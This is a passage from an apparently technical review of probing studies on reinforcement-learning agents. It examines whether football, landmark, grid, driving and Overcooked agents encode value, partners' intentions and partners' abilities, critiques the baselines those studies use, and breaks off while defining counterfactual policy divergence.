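*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) examines the effect of separating the actor's representation from the critic's, using the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, the policy needs to know only whether to accept or reject the current part. The critic also needs to know how many parts are still to come, because future reward depends on that too. Similarly, a football agent's policy could send the ball to the right without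 representing how much better that is than sending it to the left.

In experiments on a set of video games, separate policy and critic networks specialised. Compared with a shared representation, the policy's representation contained 23% more information about which action the agent had taken between one step and the next, and the critic's contained 48% less. Yet information about future reward increased in both, by 37% in the policy's and 41% in the critic's. A policy with its own network can therefore still contain information about value. However, these agents learned with different algorithms from the footballers', and the measurements don't show which features of a scene the value information came from.

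The footballers' policy does learn from the critic, because each update multiplies the probability of an action by $\exp(Q/\eta)$, where $Q$ is now the sum of the four outputs before rescaling. Suppose the passer is equally likely to kick to either wing, and $Q$ is higher by $\delta$ for the receiver's wing. The improved distribution then favours that wing by $e^{\delta/\eta}$ to 1. An advantage of $\delta = 0.41\,\eta$ raises the probability of kicking there from 50% to 60%, and ten such updates would give odds of more than 50 to 1.

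This is a simplification, because the policy only approximates each improved distribution and can change only a little at a time. But with so many updates, a probe score of 60% suggests that the total advantage is small or inconsistent, or that something else is limiting the passer, such as poor aim or the penalty for departing from the movements learned in the drills. The reward for running towards the ball may also discourage passing, since the passer stops earning it once the ball is closer to the receiver. The scoring output could be higher for the receiver's wing while the sum of all four outputs was higher for the other wing.

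### Searching for value without labels

If policies do contain estimates of value, it might be possible to find them without using the critic's outputs as labels. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, tried this with agents that play Pong, the two-player video game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. They relied on the fact that one player's gain is the other's loss. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the network's internal activity when it processes the same moment from each player's side, an estimate of value $v$ should satisfy

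$$v(x_1) = -v(x_2).$$

They trained a probe to satisfy this condition, with an added term that stops it from outputting zero for every input. The method adapts Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for information in a network using logical relations between pairs of inputs instead of labels.

In the late layers of the critic, the probe found something resembling value, but in the policy network it mostly found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. These features also satisfy the condition, because a ball on one player's side is not on the other's. The condition therefore does not distinguish value from any other fact that reverses when the players change places.

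Dumas and colleagues could identify value in the policy network when they trained a probe on the critic's outputs. However, they did not measure how accurate any of their probes were, and they present the work as an initial exploration. The critic gave nearly even values until the ball had passed a paddle, so there was little variation in value to detect.

Football would offer one more condition, because the two teammates receive the same reward for every goal. A probe for the value of goals should therefore give similar outputs for both teammates and opposite outputs for their opponents. But a probe for whether the ball is in the opponents' half would also meet this condition, so some labels or a controlled change to the scene would probably still be needed to distinguish the two.

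### Separate values on and off the ball

A humanoid agent's actions are body movements, so its critic doesn't assign separate values to passing and dribbling. Models of human football often do. Ide, Someya and colleagues (2025), in *Expandable Decision-Making States for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in Soccer Tactical Analysis*, trained a recurrent network on professional Japanese matches to estimate the value of each player's options. In their model, a player with the ball can pass, dribble or shoot, among other things, while a player without it can stay put or move in one of eight directions. Earlier models gave every player the same list of actions, so a player far from the ball could choose to shoot. Using separate lists made the network better at predicting what players did.

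The model makes it easy to compare the value of a pass with that of a dribble, but the result depends partly on scores the researchers designed by hand. These scores are part of the model's input and rate how much space a player has and how promising a pass to that player is. In one example, a forward's values were low while he was offside and rose as soon as a teammate played the ball. The researchers' formula sets the space score to zero for any offside player, which accounts for the change.

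Training also pushes the values to match the choices that professionals made, so an action can receive a high value because it is common. Based on the errors Ide and colleagues report, the loss term for this imitation is more than 400 times as large as the term for predicting reward, even after weighting. Teams' average values did not correlate significantly with expected goals, a standard estimate of how many goals a team's shots should produce. Ide and colleagues suggest that their values capture parts of an attack that expected goals miss, but inaccurate values could also explain the lack of correlation.

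## Decoding where another player is heading

Whether a pass is worth making depends on where the receiver will be when the ball arrives. A football-playing agent that encoded only its teammate's current position would often pass behind a running teammate, so it would help to encode where the teammate is heading too. Liu and colleagues averaged their forecasts over many features of the game and did not test this one separately. The most direct evidence comes from simpler games, in which each player heads for one of a few known places.

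### Turning an intention into a label

A simulator can supply the labels for most probes, but it doesn't record what a player intends. Researchers usually wait until the episode is over, then label all the earlier moments with the place where the player ended up.

This label records where a player ends up, which can differ from where it intended to go. If a teammate sets off for the right wing, finds a defender in the way and finishes in the centre, every moment of the run is labelled "centre", including those when the teammate was trying to reach the wing. If another player's hidden state correctly encoded the original plan, a probe that decoded it would be marked wrong. A player that simply drifts into open space also gets a label, although it never had a plan. In competitive games, an opponent may also run left to disguise a plan to go right.

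Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, studied three agents that have to spread out over three landmarks. They used outcome labels, which record the landmark each agent ended up covering. When they submitted an extended version under the same title to the journal *Stats* (2022), a reviewer objected that landmarks are not intentions in the sense used in multi-agent research. Matiisen and colleagues responded by defining an intention as a plan to cover a specific landmark. This makes the term clearer, but the labels still don't show whether an agent planned to cover the landmark it reached.

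Labels can describe a route instead of only a final destination. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* labels every square of the Sokoban board with the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or "never" if it won't. These labels also come from the agent's later behaviour, but they change as it moves. Experimenters can instead fix the label before anyone moves by assigning each player a goal and hiding it from the others.

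### Three agents and three landmarks

The landmark game takes place on a flat surface and lasts 25 steps. All three agents receive the same reward at each step. If agent $j$ is $d_{ij}$ away from landmark $i$ and there are $c$ collisions, the reward is

$$r = -c - \sum_i \min_j d_{ij}.$$

The sum adds the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent. (The 2018 preprint omits the minus sign before the sum, which would reward the agents for staying away.) The agents do best when each covers a different landmark and they avoid bumping into each other, but the rules don't specify which agent goes to which landmark.

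Each agent observes 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. It doesn't observe the other agents' velocities. Each agent has its own policy network, with two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory. An agent therefore cannot tell which way a partner is moving, and anything it encodes about the partner's destination must come from current positions.

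Matiisen and colleagues trained the agents for 100,000 episodes, froze them and recorded another 4,000. They then trained a separate linear probe for each of the 25 steps in an episode to predict which landmark each agent would be covering at the end. Each probe uses only one moment from any episode, which avoids the football study's problem with neighbouring moments. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the observations, the second hidden layer and the network's output actions.

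Probes on the first hidden layer predicted other agents' final landmarks with 50–70% accuracy, against 33% for guessing. The extended version gives 55–80%, averaged over four ways of splitting the episodes. Accuracy rose during each episode. It was lower for probes on the second hidden layer and close to chance for probes on the observations and actions. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the second layer mainly serves to choose the agent's own action and loses some information about its partners.

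The study concludes that the agents learn to model each other's intentions. Players' destinations are easier to decode from the first layer than from the observations, but training may not be the reason. Destinations depend on comparisons of distance, which even an untrained layer can make easier to decode, and the study did not include an untrained network as a control.

The figure of 33% is also too low a baseline. Suppose the first layer encodes the agent's own destination and nothing about its partners. If the three agents end up at different landmarks, a probe that knows one agent's destination can rule it out for the others and guess between the remaining two. If the probe decodes the agent's own landmark with accuracy $a$, its accuracy for a partner is

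$$\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1-a}{4} = \frac{1+a}{4},$$

which reaches 50% when $a = 1$. (This calculation is not in the study.) The reported accuracies are mostly above that, so the layer probably does hold some information about partners, but the margin is much smaller than the comparison with 33% suggests. A stricter test would take the agent's own destination as given and ask the probe which partner goes to which of the other two landmarks.

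Even at the last step, when the partners have reached their landmarks, the probes fall well short of 100%. The explanation in the extended version is that an agent needs to know only whether its own landmark will be free, not which partner is going to which other landmark. If so, the probes' labels contain more detail than the task requires.

### Partners with fixed habits

The results above come from agents trained with a modified procedure. Matiisen and colleagues first probed agents trained in the standard way, and those probes did suspiciously well because each agent usually went to the same landmark. In one training run, the three agents went to their usual landmarks in 74%, 75% and 99% of the episodes in which each landmark had exactly one agent. A probe that always predicted the usual landmark, without using the hidden layer, would average about 83% accuracy.

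The favourites were defined by their order in the observation, so "landmark 3" is whichever landmark is listed third, and its location changes between episodes. Because the same three agents always trained together, they could settle who goes where by convention. An agent that always takes landmark 3 doesn't have to watch its partners, and they can rely on it to go there without watching it.

To break the convention, Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents at the start of each training episode. The order determines where each partner's coordinates appear in an agent's observation, so an agent could no longer assume that the partner listed first would go to a particular landmark. The probe results of 50–70% come from these shuffled agents. Shuffling weakened the habits but may not have eliminated them, because the three separate networks could each still favour a different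 landmark regardless of the order. The extended version attributes the slightly above-chance predictions from observations and actions to leftover preferences.

The shuffled agents' destinations were decodable above chance from the first step, before any partner's actions could reveal a plan. Remaining habits could contribute, but the layout of the scene is enough to explain this result. The extended version suggests that the prediction may rest on assuming that each agent goes to its nearest landmark.

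A rough calculation shows how far that assumption could go. Suppose the agents start at independent random positions and each landmark is equally likely to be an agent's nearest. The chance that a given landmark is nearest for at least one of the three agents is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.70.$$

Only one agent can take each landmark, so on average at most 70% of agents can go to their nearest one, and fewer if some landmarks are more central than others. Guessing that each agent will go to its nearest landmark could therefore be correct up to 70% of the time at the first step, and more often later as the agents approach their destinations. The study does not report how often its agents went to their nearest landmark, so the decoded "intentions" may be only a rough measure of which landmark each agent is closest to.

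### Partners that always go to the same landmark

A convention stops working when the partners don't share it. To test the agents with unfamiliar partners, Matiisen and colleagues replaced two of the three with simple programs that each go straight to a fixed landmark. They called these "Sheldon" agents, after the character in *The Big Bang Theory* who always sits in the same spot. The remaining trained agent has only one free landmark to cover. The researchers counted the episodes in which all three landmarks ended up covered.

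The table shows one training run of the original, unshuffled agents. In each cell, the left figure is how often the agent covered that landmark when playing with its usual partners, and the right figure is the success rate when that landmark was the only free one.

| Trained agent | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74% / 65% | 25% / 42% | 1% / 3% |
| Agent 2 | 25% / 28% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 2% |
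| Agent 3 | 1% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 99% / 78% |

With its usual partners, the team covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. With fixed partners, the success rate was higher when the free landmark was the agent's favourite, because those partners always cover the other two. It fell to between 2% and 5% when the free landmark was one the agent almost never visited. An agent that chose its landmark by inferring where its partners were going would not show this pattern, since the fixed partners' destinations are very easy to infer.

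The failures in the table are from the original agents, while the cleaner probe results are from the shuffled ones, so together they don't show that the agents encode their partners' destinations but ignore them. A probe on the original agents could succeed entirely because of their partners' habits, so its success doesn't establish that those agents encode the destinations.

With fixed partners, the shuffled agents covered all the landmarks in 40% of episodes, averaged over five training runs, compared with 31% for the original agents. The difference is only just significant ($p = 0.044$), and the test treats nine combinations of agent and landmark from each run as independent samples. With their usual partners, the shuffled agents did worse, at 43% against 55%, as one would expect if the conventions had been useful.

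Shuffled agents succeed 43% of the time with familiar partners and 40% with unfamiliar ones, but this small drop understates how much worse they do their own part, because the unfamiliar partners are fixed and more reliable. If each of three shuffled agents does its part independently with probability $p$, a team success rate of 43% means $p^3 = 0.43$, so $p \approx 0.75$. An agent that did its part equally well alongside two partners that never fail would succeed about 75% of the time. The independence assumption is crude, but 75% is far above the observed 40%.

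Some of that gap may come from collisions rather than a failure to read intentions. The shuffled agents averaged 0.5 collisions with familiar partners and 4.9 with the fixed ones, which head straight for their landmarks. An agent could know exactly where a partner was going and still fail because the partner kept bumping into it. But collisions cannot easily explain why the original agents failed at some landmarks and not others, because the fixed partners behave the same way in every combination.

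Matiisen and colleagues also tried giving all three agents the same network, as the football study does with teammates, so the agents could not each have a different favourite. These agents succeeded in only 33% of episodes when playing together, but in 38% with fixed partners. A fourth version trained several alternative networks for each agent. This raised success with familiar partners to 61% but left it at 30% with the fixed ones, because the agents still developed favourites. Training with more partners does not guarantee that an agent learns to look at what they do.

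### A partner with a hidden goal

In the landmark game, the initial layout already reveals much about where another player is heading. A 2026 blog post by Cao, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, describes a small experiment that avoids this problem. Two agents start in a shared area at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and must reach goals at the end of three corridors. The game privately assigns each agent a goal, so one agent can learn where the other is going only by watching it move. The agents are penalised if they collide in a corridor.

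Cao used a recurrent network adapted from the Sokoban work, whose internal state has the same layout as the board, and probed it for the partner's corridor. At the start, the probe's F1 score, averaged over the three corridors, was 0.344, which is about chance. By the fifth step it had risen to 0.903. The low starting score suggests that neither habits nor the starting positions revealed the corridor. The rise is consistent with the agent's network gathering evidence from the partner's movements.

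However, it may not need to accumulate that evidence. After five steps on such a small grid, the partner could already be at the entrance to its corridor, and a probe given only the partner's current column would then do well. Cao reports no probe on the current observation, so the result could reflect either a memory of the partner's movements or an encoding of its current position.

Cao then tried to change what the agent encoded by adding the probe's direction for one corridor to the agent's internal state during play. This slightly shifted the action probabilities but did not change the agent's longer-term behaviour. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random direction (1.35 times as large). Cao's explanation is that the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor need not be the one the policy responds to. It is also possible that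 the agent does not use the information at all, or that the edit was too crude. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that revealing causal effects on difficult levels required a more precise edit than simply adding a probe's direction.

Both agents also used the same network. Cao worries that the decoded intention might be a by-product of these shared weights and plans to train the agents separately. The agent cannot get the partner's goal from the shared weights, because the goal changes from episode to episode, but the weights do make the partner move just as the agent would. The probe may therefore show only that the agent can interpret a copy of itself. Pairing the agent with an independently trained partner that takes different routes to the same goals would test this.

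An attempt to repeat the work in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot and serve the soup, was less successful. Cao used existing agents whose networks compress the whole kitchen into 64 numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular place. Adding a direction associated with a dish lowered the team's score by 20 points, but Cao could not tell whether the agent now represented a dish in its own hands, in its partner's or on a counter. The drop in score is therefore no evidence about whether the agent had inferred its partner's plans.

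### Where other vehicles will be

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed simulated drivers for where other vehicles would be one to four seconds later. They divided the surrounding area into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, and trained linear probes to predict which square a vehicle would be in. One of the drivers was trained by reinforcement learning in traffic made up of other learning agents, and another was trained to imitate recorded human drivers.

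Jeon and colleagues' results do not support a simple link between skill and anticipation. As training grew from 100 driving scenes to 10,000, the reinforcement-learning driver's rate of reaching its goal rose from 49% to 99%, and its collisions with vehicles fell from 9% to 2%. But the advantage of probing its network instead of its raw input shrank. For predictions four seconds ahead, probing the network gave an F1 score 0.057 higher than probing the raw input after training on 100 scenes, but 0.008 lower after 10,000. They infer that the better driver concentrates on the near future and discards information about the more distant future. However, the probes for the 10,000-scene run also had far more training examples, which may have helped the raw-input probe catch up.

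The imitating driver resembles the landmark agents in that its earlier layers gave better predictions of other vehicles than its later ones, while with enough training the later layers became better at predicting the driver's own position one second ahead. In both cases, the network seems to lose some detail about others as it computes its own action. The loss for other vehicles is small, though, at most 0.016 in F1, and the overall F1 score for predicting them stayed below 0.1.

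Before a collision, the probe's signal for nearby vehicles became strong only in the last second or so, which Jeon and colleagues regard as too late to avoid the crash. They also altered the network's representation of another vehicle's future position, and the reinforcement-learning driver's own plan changed in 37 of 58 cases. However, they read that plan with a second probe and did not check whether the driver steered differently.

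It is unclear how much the network has to infer, because the paper lists the surrounding vehicles' goal coordinates among the inputs. If the list is right, the network receives their destinations and has to predict only how they will get there. But the list doesn't include those vehicles' current positions, so "goal position" may be a mistake for "position".

### Networks trained to model other players

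Many researchers train agents to predict each other's intentions rather than relying on them to learn this on their own. In Overcooked, *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses labels supplied by the game to train a network to predict which intentions from a fixed list, such as picking up an onion, a partner has. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) trains a network to predict where an opponent is heading, using the place the opponent reached as the label.

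Decoding an intention from such a network shows that the training worked. It says little about whether an agent rewarded only for playing well would learn to encode the same thing. Unlike a probe's labels, these labels adjust the network itself. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for example, train an encoder $f$ and a decoder $h$ together to minimise

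$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h(f(o_t, a_{t-1})) - y \rVert^2\big],$$

where $o_t$ is the agent's observation, $a_{t-1}$ its previous action and $y$ the fact about the opponent that the encoder should capture. After training, they discard the decoder and pass the encoder's output to the policy.

They argue that no single choice of $y$ captures intention in every game. In rock-paper-scissors, only the opponent's next move matters, whereas a chess player also needs to anticipate positions many moves ahead. Their system therefore has separate encoders for the opponent's next action, what the opponent currently observes, the future state of the game and the agent's own future reward, and the policy learns how much weight to give each. The encoder for future reward contributed most in two of the four games they tested. In Kuhn poker, a simplified card game in which the opponent's card is hidden, the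 encoders for the opponent's observation and the future state mattered more. The same problem with choosing a label arises when a researcher probes an ordinary agent. A low score for "final destination" may mean only that the agent tracks its partner in some other way.

In one test, they froze the future-reward encoder, which had never received opponent-identity labels, and trained a linear probe to identify the opponent from its output. On 400 new episodes, the probe did well above chance in all three games tested, and consistently better than the same kind of probe on an untrained encoder. In Kuhn poker, the probe on the untrained encoder stayed near chance, so nearly all the decodable information about the opponent's identity there came from training.

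## Decoding how capable a partner is

A teammate's speed stays much the same all match, even though its destination changes from one attack to the next. A football-playing agent whose memory encoded that a teammate was slow could pass to its feet instead of into space, wherever the teammate was going. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar encoding in Overcooked. They trained agents to deliver soup with partners of varying ability, and concluded that an agent develops an internal model of its partner's abilities when it can decide which job the partner does.

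### Partners that are slow at one job

The kitchen task has two subtasks, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained a separate network for each, combined the two into a partner, and slowed the partner on each subtask with a cooldown, the number of steps it has to wait between actions. A partner's ability is therefore a pair of cooldowns $(v_1, v_2)$. They drew each cooldown independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 for training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 for testing.

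The learning agent uses a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, with 128 numbers in its hidden state. Besides moving around and handling food, it has an extra action that sets which subtask the partner works on. Its own cooldown is always 2. The researchers found that a faster agent learned to play without depending on the partner, while a slower one struggled to learn an effective policy. They chose a game in which the partner's ability matters. That is a reasonable way to test whether needing to track a partner's ability leads an agent to encode it, but it doesn't show how often agents in other games need to do this.

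An agent can't detect a partner's cooldown from a single observation, because a partner standing by the onions looks the same whether it will act on the next step or in nine steps. The agent needs to register the interval between the partner's actions, which shows only how fast the partner is at its current job. To compare the two jobs, the agent must see the partner do both and retain something about the first while the partner does the second. The interval can also be misleading, because the partner may be waiting for soup to cook or for the agent to get out of its way.

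### The probe and the three training conditions

Mon-Williams and colleagues averaged the agent's hidden states from the start of an episode up to step $t$,

$$\bar h_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} h_k,$$

and trained linear probes to classify the partner's cooldown from this average. They fitted a separate probe for each of the two cooldowns and for each value of $t$. The data came from 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, with 20 episodes per partner and layout, each from a different random seed. For each partner, 16 of the 20 seeds went into training and 4 into testing, which makes 736 training episodes and 184 test episodes per layout. As in the landmark study, an episode contributes only one example to any given probe.

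The three agents compared used the same kind of recurrent network. One trained with varied partners and could set the partners' subtask. Another also trained with varied partners but had no control over what they did, and the third trained with a single partner that never changed.

At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than chance on any of the three agents, but their accuracy rose as the episode went on. It was highest for the agent that had varied partners and could control their work. It was lowest for the agent that had varied partners but no control, below even the agent that had met only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that being able to influence a partner creates the pressure to model it.

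Comparing networks of the same design is useful because the design alone can't explain a difference between them. The comparison partly makes up for a weak baseline, which trained the same probe on random numbers instead of an untrained network's hidden states. Random numbers contain no information about the episode, so beating them shows only that the hidden state is related to the partner's speed in some way.

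The single-partner agent shows how much a probe can decode when training doesn't reward an agent for encoding its partner's ability. Its partner's cooldowns never varied in training, so it gained nothing from distinguishing fast partners from slow ones. Yet in testing, a probe of its hidden state could tell partners of different speeds apart. This is probably because a fast partner fills the pot sooner and is in different places at different times, and the hidden state reflects those events. The evidence for a learned partner model is therefore how much better the probe does on the first agent than on the single-partner agent, which is a smaller margin than the one over random numbers.

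The low score of the agent without control is harder to interpret. According to the study's appendix, its partner switched subtasks halfway so that the agent could observe both. If this means halfway through each episode, the agent cannot tell during the first half how fast the partner is at the other subtask, and a probe for that cooldown can only score at chance. Averaged over the two cooldowns, the probes would then show only half the usual advantage over chance, even if the agent encoded what it observed as well as the others did. An agent with control can get the same information much earlier by switching the partner's subtask.

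The differences also come from only a few networks. For most of the agents, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained five copies per layout and kept only the one with the highest return, so the results don't show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

### What averaging contributes

Averaging hidden states can give the probe information that the agent never had in memory at any one time. Suppose one unit equals 1 on steps when the partner acts and 0 on all the others, and retains nothing from one step to the next. If nothing blocks a partner with cooldown $v$, the unit's average over the episode is about

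$$\frac{1}{v+1},$$

or 0.25 for a cooldown of 3 and 0.11 for a cooldown of 8. A probe could read the partner's speed from this average, although the agent itself would have no estimate of it. Accuracy would also rise during the episode, since longer averages are less noisy, so the rising curves don't establish that the agent accumulates evidence about its partner.

A stricter probe would use a single hidden state $h_t$, recorded while the partner is serving soup, to predict how fast the partner prepares ingredients. The partner's behavior at that moment wouldn't directly show this speed. If the probe succeeded, and the speed couldn't be inferred from the agent's own commands, that would be good evidence that the network had retained information about it.

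### The agent's own commands

The agent's commands also carry information about the partner, because a good agent usually assigns its partner to the job that partner does faster. The agent chooses each command from its hidden state, so the averaged hidden state may reflect how often it gave each one. A probe could then use those frequencies to infer which job the partner does faster.

This could explain the order of the three conditions. The agent trained with varied partners matched jobs to abilities better than the single-partner agent, so its commands revealed more about the partner. The agent without control gave no commands, and its hidden state scored lowest.

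The commands could help a probe considerably. Take the five testing cooldowns and suppose that all 25 pairs are equally common. Guessing $v_1$ is right 20% of the time. Now suppose the probe can tell only which subtask the partner does faster, or that the two are equal. In the 10 pairs where it is faster at the first subtask, $v_1$ is 0 in four of them, so guessing 0 is right in 4 cases out of 10. Guessing 10 does equally well in the 10 pairs where the partner is slower at that subtask, and in the five ties the probe is right once. The total is

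$$\frac{4 + 4 + 1}{25} = 36\%,$$

with no information about the actual speeds beyond their order. (The study reports a "distance-aware" accuracy, which presumably gives credit for near misses, so this figure can't be compared directly with its plots.)

An agent can't reliably choose the job its partner does faster unless something about the partner has affected its network, but it doesn't need a lasting estimate of the partner's ability. For example, it could switch the partner to the other job whenever the partner has done nothing for five steps. A partner with cooldowns of 1 and 9 would then spend most of its time on the job it does well, and the agent would only need to remember the last five steps.

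Probing for the sum $v_1 + v_2$, the partner's overall slowness, can separate these explanations. Knowing which job is faster doesn't help predict the sum, because swapping the two cooldowns reverses their order without changing the sum. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used a similar property of sums and differences to separate action values from choice probabilities.

Another option is to ignore the agents' commands during testing and switch the partner's job on the same random schedule in all three conditions. Each agent would then have the same chance to observe both speeds, and the partner's jobs would no longer depend on its ability. The hidden state might still reflect the command the agent was about to give, so the researcher should also compare the probe with one trained on the commands alone.

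### New partners and new combinations

The data is split by seed, so all 46 partners appear in both the training and test sets. The probe is therefore never tested on the speed of a partner missing from its training data, and it may partly be recognising particular pairs of cooldowns. The conditions can still be compared because they all used the same split, but this limits what we can infer from the accuracy about how the network organises the information.

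Holding out whole combinations of speeds would be more informative. A researcher could train the probe for $v_1$ on partners that are fast at one job and slow at the other, then test it on partners that are fast at both or slow at both. If the hidden state encodes the two speeds separately, the probe should still work. If it encodes only which job the partner does better, the probe will fail, because that information doesn't distinguish the two kinds of test partner.

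The study has stronger evidence about the agents themselves, which Mon-Williams and colleagues tested with new partners in the five layouts, using eight combinations of cooldowns. The recurrent agent trained with varied partners delivered more soup than both the single-partner agent and a feed-forward agent, which has no memory. It also gave better orders. The larger the gap between a partner's speeds at the two jobs, the more time the partner spent on the job it did faster, and this correlation was stronger than for the other two agents.

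Four of the 25 possible "unseen" test pairs could have come up in training, because cooldowns of 2 and 3 occur in both the training and testing sets. But the sets differ enough that memorising the training partners is unlikely to explain the whole result. A probe score couldn't establish that the agent matches jobs to abilities, because that is behaviour. The matching shows that the agent's commands depend on how the partner performs. It remains open whether the agent keeps a lasting estimate of the partner's ability or reacts to the last few steps.

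### Changing partners during an episode

An agent that estimates its partner's abilities should revise the estimate when the partner changes. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained another agent in episodes of 600 steps. In half of the episodes, the partner changed once, at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. In the test, they always made the change at step 300, replacing a partner that was fast at ingredients and slow at serving with one with the opposite abilities.

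In all three layouts tested, the rate of soup production recovered after the change. The agent mostly assigned ingredients to the first partner and serving to the second. The researchers also mapped the hidden states with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. The average states before the change roughly matched those from episodes played entirely with the first kind of partner, and the average states after it matched those from episodes played entirely with the second kind.

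This is good evidence of adaptation, since nothing reset the agent's memory when the partner changed. However, the researchers report no probe accuracy for this test. We would also expect the UMAP result if the hidden states mainly reflected the current command, because the agent mostly gave one command before the change and the other afterwards. The five-step rule would also pass the test, because it would detect that the new partner was slow at ingredients and give it the other job.

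A more revealing change of partner would keep the best assignment the same. Suppose the first partner has a cooldown of 0 for ingredients and 3 for the other job, and its replacement has cooldowns of 3 and 10. Both are faster at ingredients, so the agent should keep giving the same order. If the decoded speeds still changed, the commands couldn't be the reason. The researcher could also block the pot for 30 steps while a partner is doing its better job. The five-step rule would switch the partner to the other job and might leave it there, whereas an agent that kept an estimate of the partner's ability should return it to the better job once the pot was free.

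The agent's own choices also limit what it can learn before the change. If it always assigns a partner to ingredients, it never observes how well that partner serves. *Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with this kind of feedback, one model of an opponent can predict the observed behaviour better than another but lead to worse decisions after the opponent changes. The proof uses a constructed process with two actions and two types of opponent, and doesn't show how often such cases arise. In Overcooked, a probe's accuracy before the change may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly the agent will adjust afterwards.

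### Agents that cannot see their partner

In the last experiment, the agent could observe only its own square, the direction it was facing and what it was holding. Its partner always prepared ingredients, and the researchers varied the partner's ability by making it take random actions on some proportion of steps, rather than by slowing it down. The agent could learn about its partner only indirectly, for instance by going to the pot and finding no soup to collect.

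These "blind" agents played with six new partners in each of the five layouts. Three acted randomly on at most 10% of steps and the other three on at least 90%. The recurrent agent trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory.

Mon-Williams and colleagues describe this as partner modelling emerging even in blind agents, but their evidence is the number of soups, and they report no probe of the agents' hidden states. A blind agent without memory also can't keep track of what it has put in the pot, so its low score is weak evidence about partner modelling in particular. The comparison with the single-partner agent is fairer, but training with varied partners could also produce a policy that works passably with any partner, such as checking the pot often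 and adding onions when no soup is ready. The average number of soups doesn't distinguish such a policy from one that identifies how reliable the partner is and adapts to it.

The experiment also fits poorly with the study's main conclusion. These agents couldn't choose their partner's job, because the partner had only one. If they still modelled their partners, an agent doesn't need control over the division of labour to do so, and having to decide how much of the work to do itself may be enough.

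Blinding agents shows how well they can do without information about others. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, removed every observation. In their game, four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose, and the team's reward depends on the accuracy of the predictions. Blind recurrent agents scored 8.94, not far below the 9.97 of recurrent agents that could observe their neighbours' previous actions. The blind agents did this by settling into fixed patterns that the others had learned to expect. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed their own cycles, the scores fell to 4.57 and 4.80, so even the agents with observations had not learned to adapt to unfamiliar players.

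But when Tessera and colleagues trained agents from scratch with these programs, starting each program at a random point in its cycle every episode, the recurrent agents learned to predict them and the blind agents did not. The agents' actions also came to depend much more on their observations and hidden states. Tessera and colleagues say this complements the Overcooked study, where the partners are also frozen and vary from episode to episode. Because of that variation, a fixed convention can't explain the Overcooked results as easily as it explains the landmark agents' habits.

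### Estimates that carry over to new tasks

No one seems to have independently replicated the Overcooked study, which Mon-Williams and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025. Later work has mostly asked related questions with other methods. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), for example, uses an Overcooked agent's prediction of the next state to infer where the agent expects its partner to move, and treats the accuracy of that prediction as a proxy for how well the agent represents the partner. This measures knowledge of the partner's next move, which is more short-lived than its ability. A partner carrying an onion will probably head for the pot whether or not it is good at serving.

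Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, set a higher standard for a partner model by requiring that an agent be able to reuse it in a different task. They distinguish capabilities, which determine what a partner can do, from goals and preferences, which determine what it tries to do. A person who leaves a heavy box for a household robot may be unable to lift it or may have decided to do something else first, and only the first explanation is of much use to the robot in the next task.

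Their system estimates a partner's capabilities explicitly, as a list of ones and zeros. It simulates how a partner with each candidate list would behave, and favours the lists whose simulations resemble what the partner did. In a study of 225 Overcooked episodes from 15 people, comparing each person with a single plan worked poorly, because people often did something else that was also sensible. Comparing them with a varied set of plans gave substantially better estimates. Any agent that judges ability from behaviour faces the same ambiguity. The behaviour of Mon-Williams and colleagues' partners is much less ambiguous because they always work on the job they have been given.

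Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest testing whether their agents' estimates are reusable by starting a new episode with the hidden state from the end of an earlier one. If that state contains a lasting estimate of the partner, an agent that meets the same partner again should assign the right job sooner than an agent starting with an empty memory. The test also needs a control that starts with the hidden state from an episode with a different partner, since any state from late in an episode might help the agent get started.

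## Testing whether the policy uses what a probe finds

Neither a probe's score nor the pass-value correlation can show whether the policy uses a fact. To test this, an experimenter can intervene by changing either the scene around the agent or the numbers inside its network, then measuring whether the agent acts differently. Starting an episode with a hidden state from an earlier one, as Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest, would be one such intervention.

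### Moving one object in the scene

Suppose a simulated footballer is about to act, and the experimenter moves its teammate to the other wing while leaving everything else in place. The policy gives one distribution over actions for the original scene and another for the altered one. Liu and colleagues call the average difference between them counterfactual policy divergence (CPD). For an object $b$, such as the ball or the teammate,

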